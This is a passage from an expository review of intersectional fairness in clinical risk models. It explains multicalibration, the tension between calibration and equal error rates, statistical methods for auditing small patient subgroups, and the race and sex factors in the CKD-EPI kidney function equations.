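The maximum subgroup discrepancy (MSD) is the largest difference, across all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of flagged patients and its share of the rest. If Asian women over 65 make up 4% of flagged patients and 12% of the rest, their discrepancy is 0.08. The measure also works on data before anyone has trained a model. For example, an auditor can compare a hospital's dataset with the census to find the combination of attributes that the dataset misrepresents most.

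The main advantage of the discrepancy measure is that the number of patients needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes, while the number of groups grows exponentially. But this efficiency depends on giving small groups less weight. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, by the same researchers, proves that a group's discrepancy equals its subgroup fairness score divided by a number that is the same for every group, so the same group is always worst on both measures.

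With five attributes, 10,000 flagged patients and 10,000 unflagged ones, the true MSD could exceed the measured one by about 0.10 under the 2025 guarantee (at 90% confidence). Group A's discrepancy is only 0.002, and reducing the margin to that level would take about 27 million flagged patients and as many unflagged ones. The formula assumes the worst case and real errors are usually smaller, but a low MSD still offers little reassurance about a group as small as A.

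The table applies these definitions to groups A and B. The differential fairness figures compare each group with the remaining patients. The model flags about 60.3% of those remaining patients.

| Measure | Group A: 0.1% of patients, 50-point gap | Group B: 20% of patients, 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness score | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Subgroup discrepancy | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 1.80 | 0.03 |
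| Unweighted gap, as in worst-group comparisons | 50 points | 1 point |

### Multicalibration

The definitions so far compare groups with each other or with the population. Multicalibration compares a model's predictions with what happened to the patients. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require that for every group g on the list and every predicted risk v,

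|(share of patients who have the outcome, among members of g given risk v) − v| ≤ α

In words, the model must be calibrated within every group on the list, such as Black patients, women and Black women.

Suppose a model gives every Black patient a 30% risk, when the true risk is 45% for Black women and 15% for Black men. If the two groups are the same size, the model is perfectly calibrated for Black patients as a whole. Adding Black women to the list of groups an auditor checks exposes the error. The groups can overlap, and they need not involve protected attributes. The auditor could also include patients with diabetes, or patients who live far from a hospital.

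A small group gets full protection if it is on the list, because its error is not multiplied by its size. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share of the population, because including smaller groups greatly increases the amount of training data. By their formula, lowering the minimum from 10% of patients to 0.1% multiplies the number of patients that is enough to train such a model by 1,000, while going from 100 listed groups to 10,000 only doubles it. The definition also lets a fraction α of each group fall outside the requirement, so with α at 5%, the predictions for one member in twenty can be arbitrarily wrong.

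Later versions of multicalibration treat small groups in different ways. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses a fixed list of groups and a minimum group size, set as a share of the data. Its main multicalibration score does not divide a group's total error by the group's size, so errors in small groups count for less, as they do in subgroup fairness. *MCGrad* (2025) adjusts each group's error for the chance variation expected in that group. A claim that a model is "multicalibrated" therefore means little for small groups unless the developer also reports the list of groups, the minimum size and how errors are added up.

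A fixed tolerance can also be too lenient for rare outcomes. If α is 5 percentage points, a model passes even if it predicts a 1% risk for a group whose true risk is 4%. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes proportional multicalibration, a variant that La Cava, Lett and Wan designed for predicting hospital admissions. It gives errors more weight when the predicted risk is low.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that estimating how far an existing model is from multicalibration can take more computation than training a multicalibrated one. This matters when there are too many groups to check one by one, but a hospital with 120 groups can check them all.

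### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A hospital might want a model that is calibrated in every group and has the same error rates across groups. This is generally impossible when the groups have different disease rates, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

Let p be the share of a group that has the disease. Let a be the average risk the model gives to the members who are ill, and b the average risk it gives to those who are not. If the model is calibrated, its predicted risks add up to the actual number of cases:

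p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Rearranging gives

b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If a and b are the same in two groups, the left side is the same for both, so p must be the same too. Therefore, if the disease is more common in one group, a calibrated model must give different average risks to the two groups' ill patients, their healthy patients, or both. The only exception is a perfect model, which gives every ill patient a risk of 100% and every healthy patient 0%.

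A similar conflict affects yes-or-no flags. In the example below, the model flags 80% of the ill patients in each group, and half of the patients it flags in each group are ill.

| | Group with more disease | Group with less disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 200 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 950 (4%) |
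| Flagged patients who are ill | 160 of 320 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The false-positive rate is 20% in the first group and 4% in the second. To equalize the rates at 20% without changing who is correctly flagged, the hospital would have to flag 190 healthy patients in the second group instead of 40. Of all the flagged patients in that group, 17% would then be ill. The model could still correctly report their risk as 17%, but a flag would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups.

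*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated model can equalize either missed disease or false alarms across groups, but not both. Even then, the result is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions, which in a clinic would mean discarding useful information about some patients.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose calibration over equal error rates, using the example of Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Even accurate predictions from a genetic testing company may produce more false positives among Ashkenazi customers. Lowering these customers' predicted risks to equalize the error rates would mislead the people most likely to need the warning.

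The conflict between fairness criteria tends to get worse as auditors divide patients more finely, because disease rates differ more between combined groups. In the Swedish study of COVID-19, the risk of going to hospital was almost 80 times as high in one group as in another. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) note in *What is Fair?* that a model can satisfy several criteria at once if auditors allow small deviations. That helps when disease rates are close, but not when they differ as much as in the Swedish study.

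### Should a model flag every group equally often?

Statistical parity requires a model to flag the same share of every group. The versions of subgroup fairness and differential fairness described above both use this standard, which comes from settings such as hiring and lending. Gao and colleagues report that health researchers seldom use it, because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women, so a perfect model would flag a larger share of women than men and fail the test. To pass, the model would have to miss women who have the disease or flag men who do not.

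Foulds and colleagues defend parity by arguing that differences in risk or merit between groups often result from injustice, so a model that reproduces those differences makes the injustice worse. This argument is strong for university admissions, where a positive prediction brings an opportunity. In medicine, the same premise often supports the opposite conclusion. If racism has raised Black women's risk of a disease, a model that flags them no more often than anyone else will leave more of them untreated.

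Foulds and colleagues also offer a weaker standard that suits medicine better. It subtracts the ε of the recorded outcomes from the ε of the model, so it counts only the inequality that the model adds. But it treats the records as correct, even where illness went undiagnosed.

Rates of positive predictions can still serve as a warning sign. Gao and colleagues describe a study of heart failure patients that compared how often models labelled different ethnic and racial groups as high risk. The differences were most evident in models that left out patients' social circumstances.

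### When treatment changes the recorded outcome

All these error rates assume that the records show who would have become ill without treatment. Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, the records may not show this. If the model flags a patient and doctors prevent her illness by treating her, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them. Its true sensitivity is 80% in both groups. Treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the flagged patients in the first group but only 20 in the second, perhaps because doctors treat the second group less often.

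| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 80 |
| Saved by treatment | 60 | 20 |
| Recorded as deteriorating | 40 | 80 |
| Flagged, among those recorded as deteriorating | 20 (50%) | 60 (75%) |

The model works equally well for both groups, but the second has had worse care, so an ordinary audit would wrongly conclude that the model works much worse for the first. In other cases, the same distortion could hide a real difference.

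Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, address this by defining errors in terms of Y⁰, the outcome a patient would have had without treatment:

counterfactual false-negative rate = P(not flagged | Y⁰ = 1, group g)

counterfactual false-positive rate = P(flagged | Y⁰ = 0, group g)

The counterfactual false negative rate is the share of patients the model misses among those who would have had the outcome if untreated. The counterfactual false positive rate is the share it flags among those who would not have had the outcome if untreated. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) had earlier used such rates for one attribute at a time. Some researchers use "counterfactual fairness" for the different question of what a model would have predicted if the patient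 had been of another race or gender. Wastvedt and colleagues avoid that approach, partly because its causal assumptions are hard to justify for categories that society creates.

Nobody can observe Y⁰, the outcome without treatment, for a treated patient, so the method relies on untreated patients and gives more weight to those who resemble treated ones. An untreated patient who had a 75% chance of treatment counts as four people, representing themselves and three similar patients who were treated. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome, and if every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated. If doctors treated sicker-looking patients and nobody recorded how ill they looked, the estimates will be wrong.

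Wastvedt and colleagues compare every pair of groups and report the average gap, the largest gap and the variance of the gaps. The average weights all groups equally, whatever their size, but it can stay small even when one of many groups is badly served. If 29 groups have identical error rates and the 30th has a rate 50 percentage points higher, the average gap is only 3.3 points, so reporting the largest gap as well is essential.

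They applied the method to a model that a health system in the American Midwest had used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to specialized hospitals. The data covered 3,519 patients in six groups, defined by two age bands and three racial categories. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, both the average gap and the largest gap indicated unfairness. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age band.

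This method is especially hard to apply to small groups because it discards the outcomes of everyone who received treatment. Each group must still contain untreated patients in all four combinations of flagged or unflagged and with or without the outcome. The researchers could not calculate a margin of error for the counterfactual false-negative rate among younger Black patients.

### Matching the definition to the decision

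When missing a disease is the most serious error, as in deciding whose chest X-ray a radiologist reads first, hospitals should compare sensitivity across groups. Raising the lowest sensitivity in any group is a better goal than raising a weighted average, because a missed disease is just as dangerous for a patient in a small group as in a large one. If false alarms also do harm, hospitals should compare both error rates. Gao and colleagues give the example of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, where a missed case leads to too little monitoring and a false alarm leads to unnecessary tests.

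Multicalibration is the better choice when a doctor or patient uses the predicted risk itself, for example to decide whether a preventive drug is worth its side effects. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% needs that figure to be right for people like her, and equal error rates do not ensure this. Calibration also suits programmes with limited places, provided the model predicts need. The cost-based algorithm described earlier was not calibrated for need, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

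Some hospitals use a model's flag to trigger an intervention that itself burdens patients, such as intensive follow-up after discharge. The relevant measure is then the share of flagged patients in each group who have the predicted outcome. Gao and colleagues cite a hospital readmission model, where a lower share among elderly patients could mean unnecessary interventions and stress for them.

If doctors are already acting on a model's predictions, an auditor should use the counterfactual version of these error rates wherever the records are good enough. Subgroup fairness and maximum subgroup discrepancy are most useful for searching thousands of combinations to find those where a model affects the most people. A hospital should not use either measure to certify that a model is safe for its smallest groups.

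## Can a model's errors be measured reliably in very small groups?

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using 4,400 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV database. It divided the patients into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had a median of 45.5 patients and five deaths. With only five deaths, an auditor cannot reliably tell a model that predicts 80% of deaths from one that predicts 40%. Several statistical methods reduce this problem, but none removes it.

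The study's most striking contrast is between two groups of Black women. The "other" category of insurance covers everyone on neither Medicare nor Medicaid.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Deaths flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 472 | 41 | 33 | 80.5% | 66% to 90% |
| Black women on Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 94.4% | 74% to 99% |
| Black women with other insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 40.0% | 12% to 77% |

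The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard range of true rates reasonably compatible with a small sample. For Black women with other insurance, the model may find as few as one death in eight or as many as three in four. The group has 106 members, but sensitivity depends only on the five who died. The false-positive rate depends on the 101 who survived, of whom the model flagged 19 (19%, with an interval of 12% to 28%). The data are therefore fairly informative about false alarms in this group but provide very little information about missed deaths.

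The difference between the two groups of women could be due to chance. The groups had 23 deaths in total, and the model missed four of them, three in the smaller group. If the four misses were distributed at random among the 23 deaths, at least three would be in the smaller group about 2% of the time. Researchers would normally count that as evidence of a difference, but it is weaker evidence here because 30 groups make 435 possible pairs, and this pair stands out because its results are so far apart.

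Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the 40% figure is imprecise and argue that larger groups show the same kind of hidden variation. Their published counts only partly support that argument. In the four largest groups of white patients, sensitivity ranged from 68% to 78%, but differences of that size would arise by chance more than half the time even if the model worked equally well for all four. The evidence is stronger for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Their false-positive rates ranged from 21% to 37% across four groups, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. However, the two groups with high rates were women on Medicare and men on Medicare, so a check on insurance alone would have pointed to the same problem.

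### The best-measured error may be the wrong one

The study also compared ways of making the model fairer, and one of them, reweighting, did well on some measures but poorly on another. Reweighting gives some patients' records more influence during training, usually to make up for imbalances in the data. The reweighted model had almost no false alarms in any group and scored well on accuracy and AUROC. But its typical sensitivity was only about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, compared with about 70% to 96% for the original model and the other versions.

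High accuracy is easy to achieve when few patients die. About 11% of the patients in the test data died, so a model that predicted that every patient would survive would be right about 89% of the time and have a false-positive rate of zero in all 30 groups. It would still be useless, because it would identify none of the patients who died.

This is a particular problem in audits of small groups. When an outcome is rare, the false-positive rate is calculated from nearly everyone in the group, but sensitivity is calculated only from the few people who have the outcome. An auditor who reports only measures that can be estimated precisely will therefore report the false-positive rate, the measure on which the reweighted model looked best.

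### Why the worst group is often just unlucky

Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of 30 groups, and each group has five deaths. The chance that it predicts two or fewer of the deaths in a given group is 5.8%. The chance that this happens in none of the 30 groups is 0.942³⁰, or about 17%. There is therefore about an 83% chance that at least one group appears to have a sensitivity of 40% or less, even though the true sensitivity is the same in every group.

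About ten of the 30 groups would also have a perfect score, because the chance of finding all five deaths in any one group is 33%. An auditor would typically report a gap of 60 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. The table shows how this gap shrinks as the groups grow.

| Deaths in each of the 30 groups | Total deaths | Typical gap between best and worst, with no true difference |
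|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 60 points |
| 50 | 1,500 | 23 points |
| 500 | 15,000 | 7 points |

The gap between the best and worst groups cannot be less than zero, so chance can only widen it. When Wastvedt and colleagues simulated a nearly fair model, every method they tried overestimated its unfairness in small samples and approached the true value as the samples grew.

By this calculation, one or two of 30 such groups would be expected to show a result like the two of five for Black women with other insurance, even if nothing were wrong. The Wilson interval for these women ends at 77%, just below the 80.5% for Black patients overall. That would have looked like a warning if theirs had been the only group tested, but it is weak evidence because they were one of 30 groups.

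The usual correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence from each one. With 30 groups, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 30, lowering it to about 0.17%. In a group with five deaths, the test can then reject a true sensitivity of 80% only if the model misses all five. If the model's true sensitivity in that group were 40%, half what it should be, it would miss all five only 8% of the time, so the corrected test would overlook the problem 92% of the time.

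Testing one group, chosen in advance, avoids the correction but does not help much. The model would fail at the 5% threshold only if it predicted at most one of the five deaths. If its true sensitivity were 40%, it would fail about a third of the time.

### Comparing real groups with random ones

Another way to allow for chance is to shuffle patients' group labels and see how large the gaps become. FairLogue, a free software toolkit by Souligne and Subbian, does this using the u-value, or unfairness value, which Wastvedt and colleagues devised:

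u = the share of shuffles in which the observed gap exceeds the shuffled gap by more than δ

Here δ is the amount of unfairness the auditor will tolerate. A model that treats a group badly should have a larger gap with the real labels than with random ones, so a high u-value suggests unfairness and a u-value near zero suggests little. Souligne and Subbian applied the toolkit to three prediction tasks with data from All of Us, each time with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

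The first task was to predict which of 3,880 people with glaucoma would have surgery within six months of diagnosis. Grouping them by both race and gender produced the 33-point gap in sensitivity described earlier. The gap in false-positive rates was 10 points when people were grouped by race, 1 point by gender and 15 points by both. After 200 shuffles, however, the u-values were close to zero.

*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* covers the other two tasks. One was to predict bleeding within 90 days among 12,850 people who took common antidepressants, 667 of whom bled. Gaps in sensitivity were again widest for combinations of race and gender. The other was to predict stroke in 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, using a model already designed to reduce differences between groups. Its sensitivity gap was 1.8 points when groups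 were defined by race, 3.2 by gender and 9.4 by both. According to the audit, most of the gaps in both tasks were comparable to those between randomly assigned groups.

This is weak evidence that the models are fair, mainly because random groups of the same size also have large gaps. Only 43 people who took the antidepressant citalopram were Asian. If 5% of them bled, as in the whole citalopram sample, there were about two cases, or about one per gender. With one case, the model's sensitivity for Asian women could only be 0% or 100%. Shuffling the labels produces equally extreme results, so even a model that missed every bleed among Asian women would probably not stand out.

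The test's 10-point tolerance also affects the result. In the stroke task, the widest sensitivity gap was 9.4 points, which can never exceed a shuffled gap by more than 10 points. If the test had used this gap directly, the u-value would have been zero whatever the cause. If the effects of race and gender simply added up, the widest gap would be about 5 points. The rest could be an interaction, but it could also be chance, because Black men and Black women probably had between 65 and 80 strokes each, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points on each group's sensitivity.

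However, FairLogue did not shuffle the raw error rates. It replaced patients' recorded outcomes with probabilities estimated from their other characteristics, which changes what the glaucoma result means. If 19% of the white men and white women in the test data had surgery, as in the whole cohort, each group's sensitivity was based on about 45 people. A gap of 33 points between two groups of that size is hard to attribute to chance. The low u-values suggest that characteristics in the records can account for the gap. Even so, the model missed more than half of the white men who needed surgery.

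Souligne and Subbian warn against treating low u-values as proof of fairness. They write that when race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, the values can fall towards zero "regardless of model structure".

The results for bleeding were less reassuring than the audit's overall conclusion. For missed cases, the u-values for the average gap ran from 0.14 to 0.315, and most of those for the largest gap were higher. The audit compares these figures with 0.1, but 0.1 is the tolerance for the gap, not a cut-off for the u-value. Wastvedt and colleagues designed the test so that a model is presumed unfair until the u-value is low enough to reject that presumption, which prevents a lack of data from making a model look fair. By that standard, the audit did not rule out unfairness in the bleeding models.

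### Structured regression

MAIHDA improves estimates for small groups by pulling them towards the pattern across all groups, and auditors can do the same with a model's error rates. In Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, the method starts with a separate error rate for each group and then fits a regression to those rates. The regression includes an effect for each attribute, such as being Hispanic or over 80, and a further effect for each combined group. It can also include clinical facts, such as how often the group's members had been in hospital. It chooses the effects that minimize

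Σ (Zₐ − μₐ)² / σₐ² + λ Σ |θⱼ|

Zₐ is the observed rate in group a, μₐ is the estimate, and σₐ² measures how much the observed rate would vary by chance. Dividing by σₐ² gives less weight to small groups, whose rates vary more. The second part penalizes the total size of the effects θⱼ. If the penalty λ is zero, the method returns each group's observed rate. If λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers choose the value in between whose estimates best predict data not used in the regression.

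To test this, Herlihy and colleagues used records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true error rates of a model that predicted readmission within 30 days. They then drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate those rates for 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women aged 80 or over.

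The regression's estimates were much more accurate than rates calculated separately for each group, especially for the small groups. Two older, simpler forms of shrinkage did about equally well, which suggests that the benefit comes from borrowing information across groups and not from this particular regression. The regression also made the confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, and they still included the true value about as often as they should. Another method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

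A 20% reduction is useful but modest, roughly what an auditor would gain from 1.6 times as many patients. It would narrow the interval for Black women with other insurance from 65 points to 52.

For missed readmissions, the intervals stayed so wide that the researchers found no significant variation between groups. They stress that this does not show equal performance, because the samples were too small to tell. False-positive rates did differ between groups, and the clinical variables in the regression could not fully explain why.

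The method assumes that groups with attributes in common have similar error rates. Like MAIHDA, it can therefore hide a failure that affects only one small group. Its accuracy in the diabetes test is an average over many groups, which gives little assurance that the method is accurate for a group unlike the others.

Herlihy and colleagues also show how an auditor can overestimate how much data they have. They re-examined five commercial speech recognition systems using 4,282 audio clips. When they treated every clip as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender. But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and a system that transcribes a speaker poorly once will probably do so again. When they averaged the results for each speaker, the evidence supported only separate effects of race and gender. Hospital data have the same problem when a few patients account for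 many admissions.

### Tests that adjust to group size

An auditor may only want to know whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. A common practice is to apply one limit, such as 10 percentage points, to every group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this causes false alarms in small groups and misses real but smaller gaps in large ones.

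*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative that compares each group with everyone else, using one of two tests. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions, the method uses a standard test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts from an assumption about the likely rates and updates it with the data. The default, a flat prior, treats all possible rates as equally likely. The auditor reports a disparity if the resulting 95% interval for the gap excludes zero.

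The most useful part of this work is a calculation of when a group is too small to test at all. Suppose a model flags 10% of all patients but nobody in a particular group. In a group of 20, that would happen by chance 12% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that the group needs at least 35 members before even having no flags at all counts as a disparity. Ferrara's thesis calls group sizes below such limits the "no-power zone". An auditor can work out the limit before collecting any data and say which groups an audit will be able to assess.

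The flat prior pulls estimates towards 50%, much as the adjustment for small counts does in differential fairness. If a model finds four of five deaths, its adjusted sensitivity is 71% instead of 80%. When overall sensitivity is 80%, the sensitivity version of the test is likely to flag a group with five deaths if the model found only two of them. An auditor who ran it on 30 such groups without correcting for multiple tests would usually get at least one false alarm.

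Ferrara and colleagues developed the test mainly for statistical parity and tried it on standard datasets, such as those on income and criminal justice. They discuss other measures but tested them less. They warn that an auditor could try several measures and publish only the most favourable result, so they recommend reporting all of them.

### Pooling information across patients

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, address the case where doctors are already treating patients on a model's advice. Their earlier method could use only the untreated members of a group. The new one starts from a simple identity:

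miss rate in a group = overall miss rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases)

If the overall miss rate is 20%, and a group accounts for 15% of missed cases but 10% of all cases, its miss rate is 20% × 15/10, or 30%. A case here is a patient who would have had the outcome without treatment.

The improvement comes from how the researchers estimate the two shares, since the identity adds no information by itself. They use the medical records of all the untreated patients to estimate each person's chance of having the outcome without treatment, and then add up those chances. A group of 100 people with five cases therefore contributes 100 estimated risks instead of five events. The method can also use data on patients who never received a prediction to estimate which kinds of patients belong to each group. It relies less on this data when those patients differ from the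 ones in the audit.

The method relies on the strong assumption that patients with identical records have the same risk without treatment, whatever their group. Intersectional researchers have good reason to doubt this. If doctors take Black women's pain less seriously, the women's records may make them look healthier than they are, and they will then be at higher risk than other patients with identical records. The method still worked in the researchers' simulations when the assumption was false, but simulations test only the kinds of failure that researchers include in them.

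They tried the method on the COVID-19 model from their earlier audit, with 3,649 patients. It gave a much narrower interval for Black patients, although the data available for the calculation included only 11 cases that the model had missed among them. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, about 55 people, the old method had estimated a miss rate of 100% with no interval. The new estimate was more plausible, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. Borrowing data from a further 8,449 patients made almost no difference, because the method gave that data a weight of only 0.4%.

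These groups were also not intersectional. Wastvedt and colleagues had too few patients to combine race with Hispanic ethnicity, and they merged 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with Asian patients. They left out people who reported more than one race. Their method let them study smaller marginal groups, but they had too little data to divide those groups by age or gender.

### What should a measure of fairness do when data are scarce?

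In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that small groups pose a moral problem as well as a statistical one. They calculate that a European audit covering nationality, ethnicity and a few other attributes could easily involve 2,592 groups. A measure that ignores the small ones may leave out the people it should protect.

The first requirement, minimal justice, is that the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others, particularly groups with a history of discrimination. Subgroup fairness fails this requirement because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's size. The second requirement, consistent conceptualization, is that a measure must follow the idea of fairness it is based on, without exceptions. A measure based on equality fails if it allows severe discrimination as long as few people face it.

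The third is incentive compatibility. A measure must not reward an organization for collecting less data or for making predictions it knows are wrong. Subgroup fairness can fail this requirement too. Suppose a model is right for 15% of one group and 85% of patients overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.01 × 0.70, or 0.007. If the hospital recruits more patients from the group and its share rises to 2%, the score doubles to 0.014, and the model looks less fair even though it has not changed.

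Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a model works well enough for every group instead of whether it works equally well. They offer two versions. The optimist presumes that a model is good enough until the data prove otherwise, and the pessimist presumes that it is not. For a group with n relevant patients and an observed rate m, the scores are

optimist's score = m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

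pessimist's score = m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

The model's overall score is the lowest score of any group. The table shows the scores, for different amounts of data, of a group in which a model finds 40% of deaths.

| Deaths the model found | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 76% | 4% |
| 20 of 50 | 51% | 29% |
| 200 of 500 | 44% | 36% |

The first row shows the result for Black women with other insurance, who have the lowest score on both versions among the 17 groups with at least five deaths in the intensive-care study. The model may therefore find up to 76% of deaths in every group on the optimistic version, but we can be sure of only 4% on the pessimistic one. Both figures are consistent with the same data, and the wide gap between them shows how little the audit established.

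The table also shows the optimist's weakness. Collecting more data lowers a poor model's score from 76% to 44%, so a hospital with such a model gets a higher score if it doesn't collect more. Himmelreich and colleagues recognize this danger, but it did not appear when they tried both versions on 18 public datasets, where scores tended to rise as they added data. However, they also retrained their models on the larger samples, which probably improved the models. Collecting more data to check a finished model that a hospital has bought does not improve the model.

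The pessimist's version rewards data collection, but its formula fails in the smallest groups. If a model identifies all five deaths in a group, m is 1, the margin of error is zero, and the group gets a score of 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result has a lower bound of 57%. Using a Wilson interval instead would fix this without changing the idea.

### How the remedies measure up

None of the three remedies meets all the requirements by itself. Structured regression applies the same rule to every group, but it pulls the estimates for small groups most strongly toward the average, so a model has to fail a small group more badly for the failure to show. A lack of data can therefore make a model look fairer than it is. Pooling has a similar weakness if the medical records understate a group's risk. Both methods estimate error rates but do not set a standard of fairness, so whether they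 meet the second requirement depends on how an auditor uses the estimates.

Size-adaptive testing is a version of the optimist's approach because it presumes there is no disparity. It cannot detect any disparity, however large, for a group in the no-power zone, although it seems to satisfy minimal justice by using the same significance level for everyone. A hospital can keep a group in that zone by recruiting few of its members. The statistical parity version can also favor predictions that a hospital knows are wrong, so the sensitivity version is the better choice for most clinical models.

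Leaving out groups below a minimum size, as Souligne and Subbian did in the glaucoma audit, is worse than any of these. It makes statistical sense, but it leaves the people in those groups without any standard.

Most of these failures come from treating "no disparity found" as a pass. An auditor can avoid this by allowing a third verdict, that the data are insufficient, and by publishing the number of cases and the uncertainty interval for every group. Size-adaptive testing suits this approach because it can identify in advance which groups cannot be tested. The pessimist's approach then places the burden of uncertainty on the hospital. If a hospital may use a model only where there is good evidence that it works, the hospital has a reason to gather that evidence.

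To meet the pessimist's standard by showing that sensitivity is at least 80%, a hospital needs records of about 25 deaths in a group if the model predicts 90% of them, and about 140 if it predicts 85%. A rule that barred every model without such evidence could deny small groups a useful tool, and doctors' unaided judgement may be no more accurate for those patients. The rule makes most sense when a missed case is dangerous and the hospital has a reasonable alternative to the model.

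Collecting more cases is still the most dependable remedy. Measuring a sensitivity near 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 deaths. At the death rate among Black women with other insurance, that means about 1,300 patients, compared with the 106 in the study. Cross-validation would provide some of these deaths without new data. It splits a dataset into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others, so every patient counts towards the audit. In a dataset of this size, it would provide about 25 deaths in the group instead of five, but the results would describe a set of similar models rather than the one a hospital uses. Reaching 60 deaths would require several more years of records or data from other hospitals, where the same model may perform differently.

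## Should a clinical model use a patient's race and sex as inputs?

Adding race or sex to a clinical model can improve its predictions on average but make them worse for some groups defined by both. Whether a model should use them depends on how its formula combines them and on how many patients from each group its developers had data on. Developers of American formulas for kidney function and heart disease have variously adjusted for each attribute separately, used a separate formula for each combination, and left out race while keeping sex.

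### One adjustment for women, another for Black patients

Doctors usually estimate how well a person's kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. An estimate that stays below 60 (millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size) indicates chronic kidney disease. In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, published this equation, as given in *Determination of the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate*:

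kidney function = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black

C is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The equation estimates kidney function 15.9% higher for a Black patient than for a non-Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that investigators attributed the difference to greater muscle mass.

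Multiplying by one factor for race and another for sex assumes that the two do not interact on a ratio scale. If the true racial difference were 10% among women and 20% among men, a single race factor would be wrong for at least one of them. The equation treats sex more flexibly than race, because sex also changes κ and α. When creatinine is above 0.9, a woman's estimate is about 25% lower than a man's at the same age, race and creatinine, even though the factor of 1.018 for women seems to raise it. Sex therefore changes the result more than race does. This matters for transgender patients, because the clinic has to choose which sex to enter.

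In 2021 CKD-EPI fitted a new equation without race. According to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, the new equation keeps a factor of 1.012 for women, its other constants differ slightly from those in the earlier equation, and the National Kidney Foundation recommends it. The table shows the results of both equations for 60-year-olds with a creatinine level of 1.4.

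| Patient | 2009 equation | 2009 equation without the race factor | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Other man | 54 | 54 | 58 |
| Black woman | 47 | 41 | 43 |
| Other woman | 41 | 41 | 43 |

The new equation gives Black and other patients the same estimate, between their two old ones. If their average kidney function differs at a given creatinine level, the new estimate will be slightly wrong for both. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else.

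A lower estimate of kidney function can help or harm a patient. In the United States, people can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20. With the race factor, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 20 got 23 and had to wait to start. But a lower estimate can also lead doctors to reduce or withhold some drugs.

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that deleting the race factor from the old equation would classify about 981,000 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising its prevalence among them from 5.8% to 10.4%. The 2021 equation should have a smaller effect, because it gives higher estimates of kidney function than the old equation without the race factor.

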